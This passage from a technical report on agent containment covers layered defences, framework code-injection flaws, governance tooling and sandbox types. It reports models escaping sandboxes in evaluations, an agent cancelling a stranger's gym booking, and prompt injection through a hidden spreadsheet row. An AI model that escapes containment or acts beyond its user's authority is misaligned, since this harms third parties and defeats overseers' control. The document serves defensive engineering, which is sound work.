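10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected compromises a year

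That is about one compromise every ten years. The company would expect 100 a year without the sandbox. Without the filter, it would expect ten a year if the sandbox failed for 0.1% of all inputs, so even an unreliable filter is well worth having.

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if 0.1% is the sandbox's failure rate for inputs that have already passed the filter. A company that tests the layers separately will instead measure the sandbox's failure rate over all hostile inputs. Suppose a skilled attacker sends 100 of the 10,000 hostile inputs, all 100 pass the filter, and ten of them also defeat the sandbox. The other 9,900 are crude and defeat neither layer. In separate tests, the filter would still fail on 1% of inputs and the sandbox on 0.1%, but the company would suffer ten compromises, a hundred times as many as it had calculated.

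A shared component can do similar damage. If the runtime is allowed to change the sandbox's settings, an input that takes over the runtime may remove both layers. If one input in 10,000 does this, the expected number of compromises rises by one, from 0.1 to 1.1.

Correlation can also make the average misleading without changing it. Suppose the sandbox is perfect except for a 0.1% chance of a flaw that every hostile program can exploit. The expected number of escapes is still 0.1, but it now reflects a small chance that every hostile program escapes.

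| Assumption | Expected compromises a year |
|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.1 |
| The same skilled attacker beats both | 10 |
| One input in 10,000 disables both layers | 1.1 |
| A 0.1% chance of one flaw that every hostile program can exploit | 0.1, from a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 |

The strongest practical reason for keeping the sandbox outside the runtime is that the filter and the sandbox are then less likely to fail together. They could still fail together, because a model or attacker good enough to beat the filter may also be good at finding flaws in sandboxes.

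A real figure for the sandbox would be hard to get. Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own computers. Every team he knew of had succeeded, and its client learned of some flaws. If a team failed, he wrote, the client could say only that the system's security was unknown.

### Flaws in the boundary

Sandboxes sometimes fail, and capable models now find the flaws themselves. CoSAI describes a test of nine leading models against a hardened sandbox. Some got past its filter on requests to the kernel because the filter ignored a second way of numbering the same requests. Linux's documentation had warned about this type of mistake for a decade. Newer models in the test did not find the gap, and CoSAI tentatively links this to safety training. It adds that anyone with an open model can train such restraint away.

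A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations. According to CoSAI, OpenAI's models combined previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a software package server, to escape a sealed environment and break into Hugging Face's production systems. The models escaped through software that the environment depended on, so a sound kernel or hypervisor would not have been enough to contain them.

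These failures weaken the claim that an operating system enforces its limits "whatever the model decides", because the limits hold only if the model hasn't found a flaw in the system or in something it permits. But they don't make the runtime a better place for the boundary. The runtime runs on top of an operating system, so a check inside it is exposed to the kernel's flaws as well as its own. A sandbox flaw is also usually a specific bug that an engineer can fix for every user at once, whereas an attacker can still try another wording after a prompt filter is corrected. CoSAI recommends testing the sandbox automatically before each run, for instance by confirming that a forbidden connection fails.

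### Cost and convenience

Isolation takes computing power and engineering time, and it makes agents less convenient to use. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Respondents complained that the environment was laborious to set up and that sharing files with it was awkward. Prasakis recruited them through his professional network, Georgia Tech, and a start-up community in Zurich, and he treats the results as anecdotal. He was also designing a product to solve the problem.

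Even so, the objection matters, because a sandbox that people leave switched off contains nothing. If the 100 hostile inputs that passed the filter in the calculation above were spread across users like those in the survey, at least 60 would reach machines with no sandbox, and improving the sandbox would not protect those users. The expected number of compromises would depend almost entirely on how many people had turned the sandbox on. Whoever chooses the default settings, often the framework author, therefore has a large influence on how much code is contained.

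Doing without isolation is also expensive. Anderson attributed part of the Air Force's expenses to its lack of trustworthy shared systems. Without them, it ran separate computers for separate purposes and cleared every user for the most secret material on a machine. He thought better security might cut the cost of running its classified systems by 20 to 40%. A company that doesn't trust its sandboxes has a similar choice between buying a separate machine for each agent and keeping the agents away from anything valuable.

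### What the operating system has no record of

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a personal agent, built on Claude, that was trying to book a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's. CoSAI treats this as a failure of authority, not containment. The agent was allowed to use the booking system, and no sandbox that let it do its job would have prevented the cancellation.

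The reference monitor has the same limit. Anderson's design assumes that the computer has identified every user, and it checks what each program does against that user's rights. Prompt injection lets someone else determine what a program does with those rights. The code that row 14 prompted runs with the rights of the employee, or of whatever account the deployer gave the agent, and the kernel has no record that a supplier wrote the text that led to it. The deployer can reduce the damage by giving the agent an account with fewer rights than the employee has, but the kernel will still allow any command within those rights, whether it came from the supplier or the employee.

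A permitted action can still do harm through its content. An agent may be allowed to write a file, for example, and the file may contain a false price list or a malicious program for someone else to run. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor judging such content before delivery faces the same undecidable questions as a checker that reads code before it runs. Secrecy is hard to enforce for a related reason. A sandbox can block the network, but it can't establish that the answer on the employee's screen reveals nothing from a confidential file. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can always confirm compliance with rules of this kind, or always confirm a breach.

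A limit that must hold against hostile code can't depend on the model's judgement, and it can't be enforced from within the code's own process or under an account that the code controls. For an agent with a general-purpose interpreter, the limit therefore has to be enforced by the operating system, a hypervisor or a separate machine.

Concluding that code should be contained outside the agent runtime doesn't settle which company has to do the work. A framework author can ship a runtime that starts every interpreter in a properly configured sandbox, which the operating system still enforces. A deployer can rent an excellent virtual machine and still expose the whole company's files by copying them into it. Any check that depends on who asked for the work, or on which text came from a stranger's file, still has to start in the runtime.

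## What the agent runtime must still do

A sandbox limits only the code that runs inside it, and the agent runtime controls which code that is. The runtime also has flaws of its own, like any program. It usually holds the conversation, the deployer's permissions and the API keys to which model use is billed, so a flaw in it can do as much damage as a sandbox escape.

### An interpreter that nobody meant to build

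The framework author has to keep text from running as code inside the runtime itself. MetaGPT, an open-source framework in which several agents divide the work on a software project, failed to do this. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from the security company Trend Micro's bug-reporting programme, traces the flaw to the function named in its title. The function used a string from outside to execute Python code without properly validating the string. An attacker didn't need to log in, and the attacker's code ran with the rights of MetaGPT's own account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0761* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

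The function's name suggests that it turned text back into a mapping, which is a table of names and values. This needs a parser, which reads text as data and rejects anything that doesn't fit the format. Python includes one, `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts numbers, strings, lists and similar values. It raises an error if the text contains a function call, whereas `eval` runs the call.

A patch is the right remedy for such a flaw because users lose nothing they need. They need the table, and a parser can produce it. By contrast, patching a data agent's Python tool so that it no longer runs arbitrary Python would remove the reason for having the tool. A sandbox for generated code wouldn't have helped with MetaGPT, because the string ran in the runtime's own process. A deployer should run all of MetaGPT in a container, but the container has to include whatever MetaGPT needs for its work, and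 the attacker's code could use all of that.

Deployers depend on the project for the patch. The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw in September 2025, asked for updates in October and November, and published it on 9 January 2026, when the project had still not provided a fix. The Zero Day Initiative's only advice was to restrict interaction with the product. A deployer with good programmers could have edited the source code, but few deployers would have known before January that the function existed.

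### Twenty flaws in ten frameworks

Such mistakes were common when agent frameworks were new. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 frameworks with a program called LLMSmith. The program starts wherever a framework calls a dangerous function such as `eval` and works backwards through the callers to a function that app developers use. The researchers then checked by hand whether outside text could travel along each path. LLMSmith found 51 paths, 44 of which could run arbitrary code.

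The paths led to 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Only Auto-GPT had none, because it ran code in Docker containers, though Positive Security demonstrated flaws in its container. MetaGPT already had two vulnerabilities.

Some of these were accidental interpreters, like the later one in MetaGPT. Griptape's calculator tool would run code as well as arithmetic, and a LangChain function for loading a saved prompt used `eval` on the file. Most of the others were deliberate interpreters that answered questions about a table by having a model write Python, which the framework ran in its own process. Developers need to replace the accidental interpreters with parsers and run the deliberate ones in a sandbox.

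Some projects used filters or restricted interpreters instead. The researchers bypassed LlamaIndex's fix through a third-party library. They also escaped PandasAI's restricted interpreter, though they credited the developers with good security awareness for building one.

Liu and colleagues also tested 51 apps, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They exploited 17, and in 16 of those they could run code remotely. They could take control of the server in 14 and get full administrator rights in four of these. Two of the four were already running as root, which was the app developer's mistake and not the framework's. Among the 34 apps they couldn't exploit, 13 malfunctioned and ten had no means of running code. Only two had a protective design, which ran the code in the user's browser instead of on the server.

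The researchers looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable, so the one-third failure rate doesn't apply to agent apps in general. The models are also old. A newer one may reject more of the hostile prompts, but the framework would still run code in the same place. The researchers doubted that conventional sandboxes suited these frameworks, because the sandboxes were bulky and strict limits might break features. That objection is weaker now that a framework can send code to a rented sandbox.

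Public records make it hard to tell how much frameworks have improved since. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub's security advisories, points out that the advisories have no standard field showing whether a language model was involved.

### From the model's reply to the sandbox

Like Velida's health-data agent, any runtime has to treat tool call arguments as untrusted. If a tool reads files, the runtime should work out which file a path really leads to before checking that the file is in a permitted folder.

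*Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, writes the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the runtime and P the policy in force. PROMPT means the runtime requests confirmation. The policy combines rules from several sources, so their order matters. Suppose the wholesale company lets its agent read anything on a shared drive, but limits today's task to one supplier's folder. The limit has to override the general permission, and *Agentao* is designed to keep broad permissions from cancelling such restrictions.

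Argument checks work well for narrow tools but do little for a Python tool, whose argument is a whole program. For that tool, the runtime's main job is to send the program only to the sandbox. This is easy to get wrong in a large framework, where a charting tool or a test runner may start its own interpreter. A framework author can avoid the problem by having a single runtime component run all code and connecting it only to the sandbox.

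The runtime must also refuse to run code if the sandbox is missing. Suppose the container service on the wholesaler's server fails to start one morning. If the runtime falls back on a local interpreter, every program runs with the runtime's own rights, but the employee still gets the right answer about prices and has no reason to suspect a problem. If the runtime stopped with an error instead, the company would lose some working time, but someone would fix the container service. The automatic sandbox test that CoSAI recommends helps here if a failed test stops the run.

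The policy, the approval record and the log should be stored where the code cannot write to them, because code can tamper with checks it can reach. CoSAI also recommends an alert whenever an agent tries to change the sandbox's settings.

The runtime must also protect secrets. Liu and colleagues found that most apps kept their OpenAI keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. A runtime that starts an interpreter in the usual way may therefore accidentally give it those keys. The runtime should start the interpreter with no environment variables and leave any secret the work requires to a credential proxy outside the sandbox.

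### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Deployers can add some of these checks to an existing framework. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents a free, open-source set of packages, released in April 2026, that checks an agent's actions against written rules. It handles a tool call in this order:

1. The model replies with a tool call, and the framework prepares to run it.
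2. The framework first passes the call to the toolkit through an extension point that it already has, such as LangChain's callback handlers.
3. The toolkit's policy engine compares the call with the deployer's rules.
4. If the rules allow the call, the framework runs the tool. Otherwise the toolkit blocks it. The log records the attempt and the decision in either case.

The toolkit also has execution rings, which Microsoft lists as its answer to OWASP's code execution risk. Processors have privilege levels called rings, with the operating system's kernel in the most privileged one. The toolkit applies similar levels to agents, along with resource limits, and can change an agent's level as it works. But processors enforce their rings in hardware, while the toolkit is a software library that Microsoft distinguishes from operating system and hardware isolation. A ring may keep an agent from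 calling the Python tool, but a container or virtual machine must still confine Python once it is running.

Microsoft announced the toolkit as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agent risks, but it is more cautious in the project's LIMITATIONS.md file, *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*.

| Subject | Microsoft's announcement | Microsoft's limitations file |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked goals | A classifier in the policy engine judges intent | The toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning |
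| Coverage | The policy engine intercepts every action before it runs | It judges actions singly and misses harmful sequences of permitted ones |
| Defaults | Security is the default, not an add-on | With no policy loaded, the toolkit allows everything; if a check fails with an error, it denies the action |
| Speed | Under 0.1 milliseconds | This covers only the rule check; messages between agents in a distributed system take 5 to 50 milliseconds |

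Microsoft's example of a harmful sequence is an agent reading a customer list from a database and then posting it to Slack. If the agent has permission to read the database and post to Slack, the toolkit would allow both steps. The toolkit also does not detect false information in the arguments of a permitted call or track which documents influenced a decision. If the wholesaler permits its Python tool, the toolkit would treat the call that row 14 prompted like any other call to that tool.

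The toolkit's default matters most to a deployer in a hurry, because a developer can add the toolkit to an agent and forget to load any rules. The dashboard will still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies whatever the rules don't explicitly allow. The file predates version 4.0, so later releases may have closed some of these gaps.

*AgentKernel* (2026) points out a different problem: the policy engine runs inside the agent's own process, where a compromised agent, or any code with access to the interpreter, can change the rules or skip the checks. The criticism isn't disinterested, because the paper proposes a rival design, but it follows from how the toolkit works. It applies most strongly where the framework also runs the model's code in that process. If the code runs in a separate sandbox, it can't reach the policy engine's memory without first escaping.

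*Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends trying the toolkit on one non-critical agent. It found no published production deployments. It also cites independent testers who called the architecture sound in theory but listed 15 ways to bypass the implementation. The toolkit is useful for applying a deployer's rules to tool calls, but a deployer shouldn't rely on it to contain hostile code.

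### Approval by people and by software

The runtime can pause for human approval when an action is neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this. The runtime scans the code the model has written for calls to tools listed as sensitive, such as those that update a database. If it finds one, it pauses until someone approves.

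Such a scan can miss a call that an attacker has disguised. Putting the pause in the sensitive tool itself is safer, because the tool then waits for approval however the code calls it. The sandbox must then block other routes to the same result, or the code could bypass the tool and contact the database directly.

Asking an employee to approve every tool call doesn't work well, because a person can only give careful attention to a few requests. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 200 calls a day and an employee spends ten seconds on each. She would lose more than half an hour a day, and ten seconds still isn't enough to read a program properly. If the runtime asks only about calls that send data outside the company, change someone else's records or can't be undone, there might be three requests a day, and she could spend two minutes on each. These figures are invented.

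The approval request also has to describe the action accurately. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction can make a hostile command sound routine, so the runtime should build the description from the tool call. It should show the actual recipient and file, and request approval again if either later changes.

Some coding agents let a model approve routine commands and interrupt the user only for risky ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute found in July 2026 that automated approval in two coding agents accepted hostile commands. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI blamed setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He told the magazine that the finding didn't rule out using agents for defensive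 security work.

His distinction suggests using automated approval inside a sandbox with no secrets or network access, where a wrong approval does limited damage and the automatic reviewer saves the user many interruptions. A person should decide whether to approve a payment or a change to a live system, because the effects of a mistake there may be irreversible.

### The gym booking

The gym incident that ABC reported shows why approval matters even when nothing has escaped containment. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, a man identified as Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent first booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. When he later asked whether he could move up from fourth place on the waiting list for another class, the agent removed the person in first place.

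Accounts based on ABC's report differ on the result. IBTimes UK reports that Andrew took first place, while Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that he moved up one position. Removing one person ahead of him would have put him third, which fits Information Age's account better.

Containment concerns which systems an agent can reach, not what it has the authority to do there. Andrew had given the agent access to the booking system, but he couldn't give it the right to cancel a stranger's place because he didn't have that right himself.

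CoSAI recommends making permission for each action depend on the person it is for, the kind of action, the resource it affects and any conditions. Andrew's agent might then be allowed to cancel only his own bookings. The booking system is the best place to enforce this, because it records who made each booking. Its supplier could have protected every member by making the system check that record before accepting a cancellation.

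Andrew's runtime could at least have offered a weaker form of protection. If the agent had used a dedicated tool for cancellations, the runtime could have checked the booking against a list of Andrew's own bookings. If the agent wrote its own requests to the gym's system, the runtime would have had more trouble recognising a cancellation, but it could still have asked Andrew before sending any request that changed a record. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve outside services or other users (ASD, 2026). The approval has to come before the action because the action may be impossible to undo. When Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it couldn't, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the waiting list.

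## How sandboxes separate code from the host

An approval request could have stopped the gym cancellation, but a sandbox has to control what a program does while it runs. Sandboxes differ in how they do this, how much they slow the program down, and which failures would let it affect the host.

Opening a file shows the differences well. Suppose the wholesale company's agent runs a program that opens two files. One is the supplier's spreadsheet. The other is a file of passwords in the employee's home folder, which the program opens only because of the hidden sentence in row 14. Without a sandbox, each request takes the same route:

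1. The program writes the file's path into its own memory and makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel.
2. The processor switches from running the program to running the kernel.
3. The kernel reads the path, finds the file, and checks whether the account that runs the program may read it.
4. The kernel returns a number that the program can use to read the contents.

Both requests succeed, because the program runs under the employee's account and she may read both files.

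### Limits on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes leave the program on the host's kernel and give the kernel more rules to apply. Linux has several mechanisms for this:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the files. The kernel looks up the path in that view, and if the home folder isn't in it, the program can't find the password file.
- Seccomp filters system calls by their type and their numeric arguments. It can stop a program from opening files altogether, but it can't distinguish these two requests, because the path is text in the program's memory and the filter can't read it.
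- Landlock limits a process to a list of folders. The kernel opens the spreadsheet and refuses the password file. A process can apply Landlock to itself without administrator rights, and it can't lift the restriction afterwards.

On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job, with the kernel checking each request against a written policy. Prasakis lists several sandboxes for coding agents that rely on it. He argues that containers isolate code less well than small virtual machines do, but he doesn't rank Seatbelt against either, because the ranking depends on which attacks the user wants to resist.

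With all of these mechanisms, the host's own kernel carries out every permitted request. The host is therefore exposed if a rule allows too much, or if a part of the kernel that the program can still call has a flaw. Seccomp reduces the second risk by blocking system calls the program doesn't need.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp to sandbox programs that agents run on a developer's own machine. It needs no administrator rights or container image. The kernel enforces rules that the deployer can state in advance, while a separate supervisor process outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on information available only during the run.

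Sandlock starts a new process and holds it while applying the Landlock rules, installing the seccomp filter and attaching the supervisor. The untrusted program begins only after these steps. When it requests the spreadsheet, the kernel opens the file because its folder is on the Landlock list. The kernel refuses the program's request for the passwords, and it makes both decisions without the supervisor.

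Wang and Zheng kept the supervisor out of decisions about paths because a path could change between the supervisor's check and the kernel's use of it. The path is stored in the program's own memory, and the kernel reads it again after the supervisor has approved the call. Landlock avoids this problem by making its check inside the kernel as part of opening the file.

Unlike a fixed list, the supervisor can redirect a program's file changes into a separate layer, which the deployer later commits or discards. An accidental deletion, such as the one in which Google's coding assistant emptied a drive, would then remain in that layer until someone committed it. The agent runtime can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, it can allow network access while packages are installed, then withdraw it for tests that don't need it. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a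 security boundary, since hostile code can use another name. The runtime can use the name as a signal, but the kernel's rules have to contain the code.

A deployer can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read the wholesaler's confidential prices without network access, then pass a summary to a second stage that has network access but can't open the price file. Sandlock enforces each stage's permissions but doesn't inspect the data passed between stages, so the summary could still contain the prices.

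Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock and Docker slow programs on an ordinary Linux workstation. They ran a program that prints a line of text, repeating the run 20 times, and took the median time. The program took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, which added about 5 of them. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. They also tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. It handled 75,200 write requests a second with Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. With Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.

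Rules that name particular hosts or web addresses slow a program down because the supervisor has to handle each outgoing message. In a test with short messages, an exchange took 55 microseconds under such a rule and 20 without a sandbox, while Docker matched the unsandboxed speed. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible next to the time an agent waits for a model's reply, but it adds up in a program that exchanges millions of small messages.

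These preliminary results come from Sandlock's own developers, who also ran ten checks of whether it applied its rules, such as refusing access to a folder that wasn't on the list. It passed all ten. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary use, but they didn't include attempts to break the sandbox.

Sandlock's design depends on the host kernel, the supervisor and the agent runtime all being sound. It tracks memory use by watching system calls, which is enough to contain a faulty program but protects less well against a hostile one than the kernel's own limits do. Wang and Zheng recommend using a small virtual machine on hosts that run hostile code for several customers. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on older versions.

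### Containers

A container combines namespaces, seccomp, cgroups and an image. Cgroups are the kernel's limits on memory and processor time, and an image is a prepared set of files that includes the program and everything it needs. When the program requests the spreadsheet, the kernel looks for it in the container's own file tree, which consists of the image and any host folders the deployer has attached. The password file isn't there unless the deployer attached the folder that contains it.

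The lookup still happens in the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape. Flaws in the software that sets up the container, or the container's own settings, can also expose the host.

In their threat model, the maintainers of containerd, a widely used program for running containers, count an incident as a flaw in containerd only if the code inside a container gains more access than the configuration granted. If a deployer gives a container write access to the host's whole file system and the code uses it, they consider that normal operation, and containerd doesn't prevent it. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, models in the SandboxEscapeBench tests (2026) escaped from containers that had known weaknesses, so a sandbox's configuration matters as well as its type.

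Docker's start-up time is a problem mainly for agents that start a new container for every command. Wang and Zheng estimate that a single task may run untrusted code dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, the waiting would add up as follows:

- Docker: 30 × 0.26 seconds = about 8 seconds in every minute
- Sandlock: 30 × 0.006 seconds = about 0.2 seconds in every minute

If the agent keeps one container for the whole session, it waits only once, but a hostile command can change files that later commands use. For the wholesaler, this is probably acceptable within one employee's question, but the next question should get a fresh container.

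Containers suit code whose authors the deployer largely trusts, and work that needs the same libraries on every machine. An agent that reads strangers' files needs a stronger boundary if the host holds anything valuable.

### A second kernel in software

gVisor, which Google developed, places another kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program without the special powers of the real one. When the wholesaler's program makes a system call to open the spreadsheet, gVisor intercepts it. The Sentry looks up the path among the container's files, checks the permissions and returns the number for reading the file. It calls on the host kernel for work such as reading the disk, but it uses a much smaller range of system calls than the program could have made directly.

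Hostile code has to defeat the Sentry before it can attack the host kernel, and even then it has only the Sentry's limited access. If a deployer attaches the home folder to the container, the Sentry no longer protects passwords stored there, because it will open any file the configuration permits.

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, gives cost figures for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. He writes that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. If the agent opens a new connection for every model call, the extra time as a share of the wait is:

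- at best, 2 ÷ 3,000 = 0.07%
- at worst, 5 ÷ 500 = 1%

An employee wouldn't notice a difference of 1%, and an agent that reuses a connection avoids most of it. The delay adds up if the program itself opens many connections. At the upper figure, a script that fetches 100 small files over separate connections would wait an extra half second, which is how long one of the faster model replies takes.

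gVisor slows file reading more. According to Maiti, reading a file from beginning to end takes about 20 to 40% longer, but he argues that this hardly matters because the model doesn't wait for files. That may be true of his agents, but a data agent has to read the spreadsheet before the model can see the result, so the delay adds to the employee's wait. The delay is at most 0.04 seconds if reading would otherwise take a tenth of a second, and two to four minutes if a job would otherwise spend ten minutes reading large files.

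Maiti doesn't explain how he measured his figures. In his abstract he describes the gVisor layer as implemented, but he later lists it as the target of a migration from ordinary virtual machines. The figures are therefore best treated as estimates. Wang and Zheng say gVisor can cause compatibility problems for build tools, which rely on details of how Linux behaves. gVisor suits a service that runs code for many users, provided the deployer tests the software beforehand and the work isn't mostly file operations.

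### Lightweight virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the program its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker and Kata Containers use microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start faster than traditional ones. Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and Kata runs each group of containers in a microVM.

When the program requests the spreadsheet, the guest kernel handles the system call, finds the file on a virtual disk, and requests its data from that disk. On the host, a program called the virtual machine monitor receives the request and reads the data from the file that stores the virtual disk. The monitor never looks up the path that the hostile code supplied, and the password file isn't on the virtual disk.

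An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control only of the virtual machine. To affect the host, the attacker must also find a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor. These expose less to the program than a full kernel does, but they can still be attacked.

If the deployer shares a host folder with the virtual machine, software on the host opens the real files on the guest's behalf, and hostile code in the guest can read or delete whatever the folder contains. Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine, but this did not protect the files that the user had shared with it.

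Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with other machines. A virtual machine protects the host, but protecting other machines requires separate network rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke through this second boundary.

MicroVMs suit hosted services that run code for strangers. E2B and Vercel, another sandbox provider, use them. MicroVMs also suit the wholesaler if its agent opens files from hundreds of suppliers on a server that holds other company data.

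### SideKernel and its users

SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for Apple computers, is a microVM. Its monitor uses Apple's virtualisation software, and the guest runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. When a developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, the program starts a temporary virtual machine and shares that folder with it. The agent can request other files, but the developer has to approve the request outside the sandbox.

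Prasakis chose convenience over strictness in several places. SideKernel shares the project folder automatically, so a hostile command can destroy the project, though not the rest of the drive. It also makes any network service that starts inside the virtual machine available on the Mac, which spares the developer some setup but could expose a malicious service. Developers can save installed packages and settings for later sessions, but this may also save changes made by hostile code, so it would be wise to save only from a session that has handled nothing untrusted.

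He compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests of features that users had asked for:

| Sandbox | Sharing files (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setting up (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The tests check whether a feature exists but don't measure speed or resistance to attack. Prasakis designed the tests and also wrote one of the products. He adds that nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Because the guest runs Linux, developers can't use it to test native Mac applications.

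In Prasakis's survey, 26 respondents were using a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Respondents could give more than one reason.

A third of the 68 coding agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be well below the 38% in his survey. However, seven of the 35 said the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some of them may have been using a sandbox without counting it. If all seven were, the survey's share would be 33 of 68, or nearly half.

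Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with networking, eight had trouble with setup, and only four called it slow. Developers like these would probably benefit more from a sandbox that comes with their tools and settings in place than from one that starts a quarter of a second sooner.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a program format that isolates code without a second kernel. Its programs run on an abstract machine that has no instruction for making a system call. A program can use its own memory and whatever functions the surrounding program supplies.

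To open a spreadsheet, the code calls a function supplied by the developer and passes it the file's name. The surrounding program checks the name and makes the system call itself. If the function opens only files in one folder, the code can't read passwords stored elsewhere. Without any file functions, the code can't open files at all.

The host is exposed if the engine that runs the WebAssembly code has a flaw or if the supplied functions allow too much. The second problem caused the failures in the seven Pyodide products at DEF CON. In either case, the hostile code gains the rights of the surrounding program, so it is sensible to run that program under process limits or in a container as well.

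WebAssembly suits small extensions with a clear purpose, such as a function that converts dates. It is less convenient for a general data agent, because many Python libraries include parts written in other languages, and someone has to prepare a WebAssembly version of each.

### Comparing the boundaries

Wang and Zheng also list start-up times for gVisor, Firecracker and bubblewrap, the Linux tool that Claude Code uses. They describe benchmarking only Docker and Sandlock themselves, so the table marks the other times as "listed".

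| Type | What handles the request to open a file | What must fail for the host to be exposed | Start-up | Cost while running | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host kernel, with extra rules | The host kernel, or a rule that allows too much | Sandlock: 5 ms added, measured; bubblewrap: about 30 ms, listed | Sandlock: none measurable on Redis; 35 microseconds per exchange when the supervisor handles messages | Frequent short commands on a developer's own machine |
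| Container | The host kernel, using the container's file tree | The host kernel, the container software, or the configuration | Docker: about 260 ms, measured | Docker: 24% fewer Redis requests a second | Largely trusted code that needs a fixed set of libraries |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with limited help from the host kernel | The Sentry and then the host's remaining limits, or the configuration | About 200 ms, listed | 2 to 5 ms per new connection; 20 to 40% on file reads (Maiti's estimates) | Many users' code, if it doesn't depend heavily on files |
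| MicroVM | The guest kernel and a virtual disk | The monitor, the hypervisor or the processor, or a shared folder | Firecracker: about 100 ms, listed | No comparable figure | Strangers' code, or a host with valuable data |
| WebAssembly | A function in the surrounding program | The WebAssembly engine, or a function that allows too much | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Small extensions with a narrow job |

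The figures come from different machines and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Even the slowest start-up time in the table is shorter than Maiti's fastest model reply. Start-up speed is therefore a weak reason to choose a boundary that depends on the host's kernel when an agent starts one sandbox per session, but a better one when it starts a new sandbox for every command.

The types also combine well. The wholesaler could run its agent in a microVM and use Landlock inside it to stop the program that reads a supplier's spreadsheet from opening the other files in the same virtual machine.

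### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

A company with hundreds of employees needs a way to create and remove these environments automatically. Many companies already use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers in units called pods across a cluster of machines. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, a formal part of the Kubernetes project meant to run unverified generated code safely.

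Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the software as an orchestrator. It creates, pauses, resumes and deletes sandboxes, each of which is a single pod with its own name and storage. The isolation itself comes from gVisor or Kata. A typical session runs as follows:

1. An administrator writes a template that specifies the container image, the type of isolation and other settings.
2. Agent Sandbox starts several sandboxes from the template in advance and keeps them in a pool.
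3. When an employee opens a session, the service that manages the agents submits a claim for a sandbox.
4. Agent Sandbox assigns one from the pool to that session and starts another to replace it.
5. The agent runtime sends its code to the assigned sandbox.

Keeping a pool of waiting sandboxes avoids the delay of starting a new pod, which is about a second according to Kubernetes (2026) and is noticeable when someone returns to an idle agent. A claim that adds its own environment variables or storage can't use a waiting sandbox and has to start a new one, so deployers can make sessions start faster by putting common settings in the template.

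Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* assigns the template to administrators and the claim to users. This division is useful because an employee can start a session without being able to weaken its isolation. The isolation still depends on the administrator choosing good settings, and Kubernetes' *Runtime API* shows that the software leaves several important ones for the administrator to decide.

| Setting | Default | What the operator should do |
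|---|---|---|
| Type of isolation | The cluster's default, usually an ordinary container | Name gVisor or Kata in the settings |
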